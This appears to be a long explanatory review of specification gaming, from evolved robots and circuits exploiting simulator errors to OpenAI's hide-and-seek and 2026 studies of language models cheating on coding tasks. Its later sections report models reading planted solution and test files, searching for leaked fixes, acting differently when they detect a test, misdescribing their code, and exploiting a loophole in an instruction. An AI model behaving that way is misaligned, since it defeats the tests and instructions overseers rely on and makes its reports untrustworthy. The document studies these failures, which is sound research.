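Experts can easily leave out a requirement because it seems too obvious to state. In one case that Lehman and colleagues collected, an evolved design for an optical system was twice as good as the best known designs by the formal criteria, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

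### Errors in the simulator

Sims also evolved creatures to swim, again scoring them on speed. Some of them reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly. Here the score was reasonable, but the simulated physics was wrong.

The simulator calculated movement by the Euler method, which advances in short time steps and treats speed and acceleration as constant within each step. The resulting errors can add energy. For a weight swinging on a frictionless spring, each step multiplies the energy by

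1 + (2πnΔt)<sup>2</sup>

where n is the number of swings per second and Δt is the length of the step. In reality the energy would stay the same. With 300 steps per second, a weight that swings once a second gains about 14% in energy each second. At five swings a second, its energy grows about 26-fold. The simulated water was more complicated than this, but the example shows why an error that hardly matters in slow movements can become a source of power for a fast twitch.

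The published version of Sims's system used a more accurate method, which estimates the error and shortens the time step where necessary. He also had to correct a collision-handling fault that threw creatures into the air when they knocked two of their own corners together in a certain way. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims presents some of these failures as outtakes in which "unexpected methods of cheating were discovered".

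Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with simulated soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved with only a few cells, and their lowest cells could sink into the ground within a single step, before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out, which made the robots vibrate rapidly and move along the ground. The researchers raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

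In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The score favoured low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the task to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He became suspicious and, after finding no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, examined the simulator. The evolved software braked so hard that the force became too large for the computer to store. The stored number rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded an extremely violent landing as a perfectly gentle one.

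A simulator can still contain errors after one is fixed. William Punch worked with physicists to find arrangements of carbon atoms with very low energy, scoring each arrangement with the physicists' own well-tested energy model. The first result put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to rule this out, and the next result broke a different law of physics. They then ended the collaboration.

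### Features of the test that nobody had noticed

A third group of failures happened because the test contained something the designer had overlooked. In another GenProg experiment, the tests compared a program's output with the correct output, which was stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still broken. One program had deleted the files, and the comparison then counted as a success for every program in the population.

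Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, self-copying programs like those in Avida, withstand harmful mutations. For this he had to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. The system tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first, but later they began to rise despite this check.

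Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so the test did not remove them. He then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because some organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. If it passed, its unmutated descendants could keep replicating faster without another test, because the system tested only new mutants. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

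Both tests ran on computers, where the designer could in principle have listed everything that a program might respond to. A physical test contains far more. Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency, from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. The target was 25 kHz. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, give the score as

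fitness = a + k (f<sub>min</sub>/f<sub>max</sub>)(f<sub>target</sub> − |f<sub>target</sub> − f|), if f > 60 Hz

fitness = a, otherwise

Here a is the strength (amplitude) of the output, and f is its average frequency over 20 samples taken 0.1 milliseconds apart. The lowest sampled frequency divided by the highest is close to 1 if the frequency is steady. The constant k converts frequencies to volts, with the target at 3 volts.

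The first term addressed the bootstrap problem. Random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, and when Layzell rewarded only oscillation in preliminary experiments, evolution did not get started. He therefore gave credit for any output, even noise. He also guarded against one kind of interference, the hum of mains electricity, which alternates at 50 Hz in Britain. The 60 Hz limit prevented circuits from getting credit for picking it up.

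Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They appeared to be amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds of sampling to score well.

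An invented example shows how such a circuit could beat an honest one. Suppose one circuit oscillates with perfect steadiness at 12.5 kHz, half the target frequency, with an amplitude of 0.1 volts. Another merely picks up a signal of 0.03 volts that averages 24 kHz and has a steadiness ratio of 0.9:

oscillator: 0.1 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.6

radio: 0.03 + 3 × 0.9 × 0.96 = 2.62

Selection would favor the radio, although only the other circuit oscillates by itself. Bird and Layzell do not describe a fix. A designer could require a stronger signal, sample it for longer or shield the equipment, but shielding would keep out only radio waves. In an earlier experiment, one of Layzell's circuits worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current flowed through the oscilloscope. Another circuit stopped oscillating when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Similarly,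 the Khepera prey did better when dim light slowed the predator's camera.

### Valid solutions that nobody had imagined

Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage to its legs or motors. They first evolved a large collection of different gaits in simulation. The computer recorded the fraction of time each of the six feet touched the ground during each gait, and kept the fastest gait for each combination of the six fractions. A damaged robot could then try gaits from the collection until it found one that worked.

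The researchers assumed that the combination in which no foot ever touched the ground would stay empty, but evolution produced a robot that filled it. In the video, the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the feet could touch the ground while the robot turned over.

The robot met the formal condition in a way the designers had thought impossible, using its body in a way they had not planned, as Sims's falling creatures did. This looks much like specification gaming, but the result was a success because Cully and colleagues wanted as many ways of moving as possible, and a robot with six damaged feet can use this one. If they had wanted a robot that carries a load on its back, the same gait with the same score would have been a failure.

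Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici were similarly surprised by two-wheeled robots that evolved to drive towards a light. They wondered whether evolution would find the textbook solution, in which each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. Many of the robots spun their way to the light instead. Spinning worked at higher speeds than the textbook solution, coped better with differences between individual robots and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner. The Khepera robots that circled in their maze moved somewhat similarly, but they failed to get anywhere, which their designers had wanted them to do.

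Lehman and colleagues classify similar results differently depending on the experiment's purpose. In one experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper to see how the arm would move a box without grasping it. The arm evolved a movement that hit the box in a way that forced the gripper open and wedged the box between its fingers. They list this under unintended debugging because it undermined the experiment. They list walking on elbows under results that exceeded expectations, although in both cases a robot overcame a limit on its body.

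They also class a circuit by Adrian Thompson as valid. It distinguished two frequencies perfectly, but it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and depended on quirks of one particular chip. The table shows how the verdict on several results changes with the purpose, which in some cases is hypothetical.

| Result | A failure if the designer wants | A success if the designer wants |
|---|---|---|
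| gripper forced open by the box | to study pushing without grasping | a damaged arm that still works |
| Thompson's circuit | a design to manufacture | to see what evolution can do with a chip |
| circuit that picks up radio | an oscillator | to study how new senses arise |
| web server without POST | a complete web server | to stop an attack at once |

Bird and Layzell changed their purpose in this way. They describe the radio as a rare example of a device that acquired a sense nobody had designed, and they argue that this could not have happened in a simulation, where the programmer has to specify in advance what a sensor can detect.

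Le Goues and colleagues also describe a test in which GenProg closed a security hole in PHP, a language for web pages, with repairs that sometimes removed a function. One repair disabled the replacement of single characters in a text. The researchers replayed 12,000 real PHP requests, and the share of responses that changed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero. They conclude that losing a function may be acceptable when a hole is dangerous and no human operator is available.

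### What an opponent can correct

Most of these systems had no evolving opponent, as the chasing robots did, to exploit weak solutions that the designer had never thought of. Sims added one in a second set of experiments, in which two of his creatures competed for a cube. Each scored higher the closer it ended up to the cube and the further away its opponent was. A tall creature could have done well by simply falling onto the cube. Sims guarded against this himself, rather than relying on opponents, by letting the creatures collapse before the contest and making taller ones start further back. Some still evolved to reach the cube by falling forward with their arms stretched out. Others knocked the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other, which defeats any opponent that only falls on the spot where the cube used to be.

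The opponent can help only with weaknesses that affect the score. Suppose the metal ring on each Khepera had registered contact with walls as well as with the other robot. A predator starting near the middle of the arena could have reached a wall in three or four seconds and scored about 0.9, wherever the prey was. No prey robot could have prevented this, so all the prey would have received nearly the same low score, leaving almost no differences for selection to act on. The researchers would have had to correct the ring or the scoring rule.

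A flaw in an opponent can also let a program score well in a way the designers didn't intend. One entry in a 1997 student competition at the University of Texas at Austin was an evolved neural network that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. It won many games by placing a mark extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include the new mark, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss. If those programs had been evolving, versions that could handle distant marks might have spread, and the trick would have stopped working. But crashing an opponent in any other way would still have counted as a win.

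### Why the cases give no rate

Researchers reported these cases themselves and usually understood the cause afterwards, so the cases are good evidence that such failures happen. Lehman and colleagues, who published a collection of them in *Artificial Life* in 2020, describe it as fact-checked. But the collection cannot show how often such failures happen. The organisers asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers in the field and chose the "greatest hits" from 90 submissions, and nobody counted the experiments that went as planned.

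The collection's conclusion that surprise is common therefore goes further than its evidence. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, though that would still rely on what the researchers remember and choose to report.

Other biases have the opposite effect. Published papers usually leave out failures that researchers fixed along the way, and the collection cannot include failures that nobody noticed. Feldt became suspicious because his scores were too good too soon, and Krcah saw the falling poles because he watched the creatures. A flawed solution with a believable score and ordinary-looking behaviour might have gone unnoticed.

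Researchers systematically compared GenProg and three other program repair tools on faulty programs from a known benchmark, using test sets of varying quality, and checked the repairs against formal specifications. In the situations they studied, the tools were significantly more likely to accept a false repair than to produce a real one. That result depends on the programs and tests used, and the cases collected so far include no comparable figure for evolved robots.

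## Hide-and-seek and reward hacking in trained AI systems

Reinforcement learning, like evolution, produces behaviour from a score, but it needs no population or random mutation. A program repeatedly adjusts one neural network so that actions followed by a high reward become more likely. If unplanned strategies and specification gaming also appear under this method, they do not depend on evolution.

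### Hide-and-seek at OpenAI

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek at the AI company OpenAI. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved about a world with three to nine boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. An agent could move, turn, grab the object in front of it and lock an object in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody earned anything. After that, each step brought these rewards:

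hiders: +1 if no seeker sees any of them, −1 otherwise

seekers: −1 if they see no hider, +1 otherwise

If the hiders stay out of sight for 100 of the remaining 144 steps, they finish with 100 − 44 = 56 points and the seekers with −56. The rule has no term for boxes or ramps.

Hiders and seekers all ran copies of the same network, which gave a probability for each possible action. A second network, the critic, predicted how much reward would follow. The training program made an action more likely in similar situations if it led to more reward than the critic had predicted, and less likely if it led to less. The program could use every step of every game to adjust the network, whereas a Khepera genotype received one fitness score for all its trials together.

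The agents went through six stages:

| Stage | New behaviour | Games played, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | seekers chase, hiders run away | from the start |
| 2 | hiders build a fort from boxes and walls and lock it | 25 million |
| 3 | seekers push a ramp to the fort and jump in | 100 million |
| 4 | hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort | 380 million |
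| 6 | hiders lock every box they do not need | 458 million |

The last count comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others come from Baker and colleagues, who also report that reaching the fourth stage took 132 million games, or 34 hours of training. A simulated Khepera run had 200,000 trials, so hide-and-seek took more than 2,000 times as many.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The fifth was possible because an agent could apply force to itself even when it was not on the ground, so if it held on to the box beneath it, the box moved too.

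Rewards were as poor a guide to progress as in co-evolution. The hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" does not describe a return to earlier strategies, as happened with the Khepera robots, probably because most of the new strategies added to the old ones. Hiders that lock the ramps still build a fort, whereas a Khepera prey robot has to stop hiding to run. The hide-and-seek network also had 1.6 million adjustable numbers, compared with 22 in the Khepera prey, which gave it far more capacity to keep old skills while learning new ones.

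The results depended on more than the simple reward. All six stages appeared in games with random walls, even with one agent on each side. One-on-one games without walls reached only two stages, and in some of these versions the hiders ran around using boxes as movable shields. Training with a quarter of the usual data per update never reached the fourth stage. Learning could take far more games when each agent had its own lock instead of a team lock.

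### Exploits of the simulated world

OpenAI wrote that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine, and Packt Hub repeats the company's examples. Some hiders used the way the simulator handled contact between objects to remove the ramps from the play area. Seekers found they could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, a hider took a box and kept running.

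The hider that ran away satisfied the scoring rule, but left no game to study. The researchers added a rule that gave an agent −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square, ten times what it could gain or lose in an ordinary step. In a simpler version of the game, they also penalised agents for carrying an object outside.

The researchers were less consistent about box surfing, in which seekers ride on boxes. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that nobody had expected it, "but it was exciting when it did" happen. The study presents it as the fifth stage of an arms race, but also lists it among the exploits of small inaccuracies that better environments should prevent. Hiders could counter it by locking the boxes in advance, so the researchers did not have to change the rules, as they did for the endless running.

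In another version, the seekers earned 3 points for each of 50 food pellets they collected, and the hiders lost as many. The researchers again froze the seekers at the start to give the hiders time to prepare. They designed the game hoping that the hiders would build a large fort around the food, but the hiders pushed the frozen seekers into a corner and walled them in with long boxes. The hiders learned to do this even with a penalty for coming close to the outer wall, though they learned it in half the training time without the penalty. Baker and colleagues call the strategy extremely efficient.

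Small changes to the world could also make a behaviour disappear. When food kept reappearing inside a central square, the hiders learned to enclose the whole square if its sides were a fifth as long as the arena's. If the sides were a quarter as long as the arena's, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

### What the agents could do elsewhere

Baker and colleagues also trained agents without opponents, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely been in before. This method resembles novelty search, and it likewise required the researchers to decide which differences mattered. The agents moved boxes a great deal when the researchers counted only the positions of the boxes, but much less when they counted everything the agents could observe. Competition did not require this decision, although the researchers had still chosen the boxes, ramps and locks.

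The researchers then trained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks. In three of them, the agents did slightly better than both an untrained network and one trained on rarely visited situations. But they learned to build a shelter round a cylinder slightly more slowly than the untrained network, even though they had built shelters in hundreds of millions of earlier games. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were tied too closely to the original game to be reused easily. Agents from the first stage, which had not yet used any tools, did about as well on the building tasks as agents from later stages.

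### A language model writes the players

Hide-and-seek began with random movements. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, started with a language model, GPT-4o, that had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code. It wrote programs for both sides of car tag, a classic pursuit game on an endless plane. The pursuer is faster but cannot turn sharply, and the evader is slower but can turn at will. The pursuer has 1,000 steps to catch the evader. If n is the number of steps the evader lasts, then

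reward of the evader = n/1000

reward of the pursuer = 1 − n/1000

This is the rule Floreano and colleagues used for the Khepera robots, with a longer trial. Each pair of programs played 100 games from random starting positions.

Each side began with one simple program written by a person, and the language model then wrote new ones until there were 250 on each side. A program had to pass some basic tests before it could play. The researchers compared four procedures:

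| Procedure | What the model had to write | Best programs |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | an improvement, after seeing how the two current programs had done | strong pursuer and evader |
| Novelty search | something different, whether or not it won | strong pursuer, weak evader |
| Quality-diversity | something different, but of two similar programs only the better one stayed | strong pursuer and evader |
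| Open loop | a new program, without seeing any results | strong pursuer, weak evader |

"Strong" here means about as good as human-written programs, or better. The differences between the champions could be due to chance. Quality-diversity also covered a wide range of programs, unlike the vanilla procedure.

Some programs predicted the opponent's position with a Kalman filter, a standard way to estimate movement from noisy measurements. Others searched through possible future moves, and some evaders represented imaginary objects on the plane to hide beside or avoid. The best pursuers searched ahead for a good direction, while the best evaders were much simpler and only moved away from where they estimated the pursuer was heading.

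None of this was in the reward, and the researchers had not asked for any particular method. But while the Khepera predators' habit of waiting at a wall came from selection alone, Kalman filters and tree search are in textbooks, so the model could have learned them from its training data. The open-loop procedure produced a strong pursuer without any information about who had won, so the knowledge must have come largely from that data. Dharna and colleagues likewise suggest that models know this kind of control problem well. For evaders, feedback from the games seems to have mattered more.

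The bootstrap problem hardly arises for such a system because even the first programs can play. The model can also replace one method with a completely different one in a single step, whereas mutation would have to pass through many intermediate controllers that might all score badly.

### When a proxy can mislead

A designer could avoid specification gaming if there were a score simpler than the real goal that never rose when performance on that goal fell. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when such scores exist.

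They call a rule for choosing actions a policy. A robot's controller is one. The true reward stands for what the designer wants, and the proxy is the reward that the designer actually uses for training. J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average, with later rewards possibly counting for less. The proxy is hackable relative to the true reward if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

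J<sub>proxy</sub>(π) < J<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) and J<sub>true</sub>(π) > J<sub>true</sub>(π′)

When a proxy reward ranks policy π′ above π and the true reward ranks it below, changing from π to π′ looks like progress but makes things worse. A proxy is unhackable if no such pair of policies exists. It may still give two policies the same score when one is better, as long as it never puts them in the wrong order.

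Suppose a predator has only three policies, and the designer really cares about the time score. The numbers are invented:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy A, closeness | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| spins on the spot | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| trails behind the prey | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| lies in wait | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Proxy A is hackable because it ranks trailing above lying in wait. Proxy B is unhackable because it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, although it scores spinning and trailing equally.

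Now let the predator choose at random. At the start of each trial, it lies in wait with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise spins. On average it gets

Proxy B: 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.23

true reward: 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.085

Trailing gets 0.20 and 0.10. The random mixture therefore beats trailing on proxy B but loses to it on the true reward, so proxy B has become hackable without changing.

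Skalse and colleagues prove that this does not depend on the particular numbers. If the policies include all the random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The result still holds if the designer considers only policies that come close to the best possible reward, or only those that nearly always choose the same action in a given situation.

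With a finite list of policies, by contrast, some unhackable proxy always exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. The prey in Nolfi and Floreano's experiment had a finite list of about 10<sup>53</sup> fixed controllers. But the theorem assumes a world with a limited number of situations and unchanging rules. An evolving robot's world includes its opponents, which change as they evolve, so a proxy that ranks controllers correctly against current opponents may rank them wrongly against later ones.

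Finding an unhackable proxy is also harder than knowing that one exists. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

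A proxy can be hackable without causing any harm, because the definition counts every pair of policies, including those that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) propose a definition based on proxies that correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when training on such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as the less strict of the two.

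The two definitions can give different answers for the predators. Training on closeness would produce the trailing predator, which has a true reward of 0.10. Under the later definition, this counts as reward hacking if the designer started with the predator that lies in wait and closeness correlated with the time score for that predator, but not if the designer started with the spinning predator, because the trailing one is an improvement on it. The later definition is closer to how people judge such cases in practice, but it also doesn't count a policy as reward hacking when the policy is only slightly better than a poor starting point.

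### How often current models take the shortcut

Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The model gets a software project, a description of a fault and tools for working on the code. It earns a reward if the code passes hidden tests at the end. Tests had the same role in GenProg. The model can pass them by correcting the fault, but also by writing code that works only for the tested cases or by finding a copy of the answer.

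Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured the last of these. They took 89 tasks from an existing benchmark and placed a folder with the reference solution and the tests inside each one. A monitoring program recorded whenever a model opened these files. The researchers ran five models without any added instruction and with four different ones. The table shows the share of runs in which a model used the files:

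| Model | No instruction | Avoid hacking vulnerabilities | Avoid information leaks | Do not access solutions or tests | Do not read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

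Across the first four models, the vaguest warning reduced the rate from 33% to 18%, and a warning about an unnamed leak reduced it to 4%. Roth and colleagues consider the vaguest warning the most realistic, because a designer who knew about the loophole would normally close it. Gemini's higher rate under that warning could be chance, but the warning clearly did not help. The rates are minimums, because the monitoring program recorded only the planted shortcuts.

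The first column probably overstates how often the models did something they had reason to think was forbidden. The researchers say a note in the folder indicated that nobody should explore it, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. A user who had left the files there on purpose might have been satisfied. The columns with explicit prohibitions are less ambiguous.

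How often a model cheats also depends heavily on the kind of shortcut, so no single rate can describe it. Roth and colleagues ran four of the five models, all except Gemini, on two other reward hacking benchmarks. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the task description, so a model can pass only by ignoring what the task asks for. The four models did this in 78 to 100% of cases. On EvilGenie, they cheated in at most 2% of cases. GLM-5.2 used the planted files most often of the four but cheated least often on ImpossibleBench.

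METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had a related problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities before the model's release (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated runs that involved cheating.

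Results for Anthropic's models suggest some improvement during 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test with impossible programming problems, and *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card, gives the rates. Mythos Preview gamed 37.5% of the problems, and 20.0% when instructed not to. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 gamed 45.0%, and 37.5% when instructed not to. In impossible tasks that required operating a computer's screen and menus, the instruction reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate was 24.0% without the instruction and 31.6% with it.

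In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported early results from a benchmark that tempts models with planted shortcuts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in about 10% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model, took it in about 30%. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) described a December report that showed the same tendency, with the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

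A lower rate of reward hacking in a test may not mean a lower rate elsewhere. peralice added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice tried only one change in wording, taken from an earlier set of experiments. In some runs that at first looked honest, Fable 5.2 had also described its solution using numbers slightly different from those in its code, which hid what the code did.

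A system can behave differently in a test without understanding that it is being tested, as Ofria's digital organisms did when they evolved to stop replicating in the environment where he tested them. Developers have some evidence of what happens inside the newest language models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32 and 36%. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

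### Selection, training data and instructions

Evolution and reinforcement learning both strengthen whatever raised the score, and the score is their only information about what the designer wanted. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) argues that this is why coding models take shortcuts. Developers build many training tasks by taking a public project and resetting it to before a bug was fixed. If they do this carelessly, the fix remains in the version history. A model that finds it there passes the tests, and training then rewards it for finding the fix just as it would for writing one.

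Gui tested whether models would still look for the answer when there was none to find. He gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, after removing all later versions and blocking the network. Nearly every model still searched, usually after a legitimate attempt had stalled. Some searched the project's history, some its raw storage and some the rest of the computer. The searches were concentrated in the hardest tasks.

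This is good evidence that the behaviour is common on hard tasks, but weaker evidence of its cause, because Gui did not compare models trained with and without leaked answers. Human programmers also look for existing corrections, and the models may have learned to do so from text. A few of the searches he counts, such as listing the installed software, can be part of honest work. In Roth and colleagues' results, by contrast, half of the models' first uses of the planted files under the vaguest warning came in the first quarter of the run, so a model does not always wait until it is stuck. The folder was easier to find than the history in Gui's tasks, which required some digging.

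The search for answers also carried over to tasks where it could not succeed. Sims's tall creatures could only fall over, which stopped working once he changed how the trial started. But a large model that has learned to look for answers can do so in a project it has never seen. Correcting one training task therefore removes one opportunity, but the model may still look for answers in other tasks.

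The clearest advantage for designers of trained AI systems is that they can give written instructions. Nobody could tell a Khepera robot to stay away from the wall, so correcting each unwanted behaviour required a new score, a new arena or different hardware. In all five models that Roth and colleagues tested, a sentence that ruled out the solution and test files removed most of the shortcuts. But an instruction is also a specification, and it can have gaps. In one run, GLM-5.2 was instructed not to read the contents of the folder. It ran the solution and tests in the folder, then wrote in its reasoning that the instruction prohibited reading the files but not running them.
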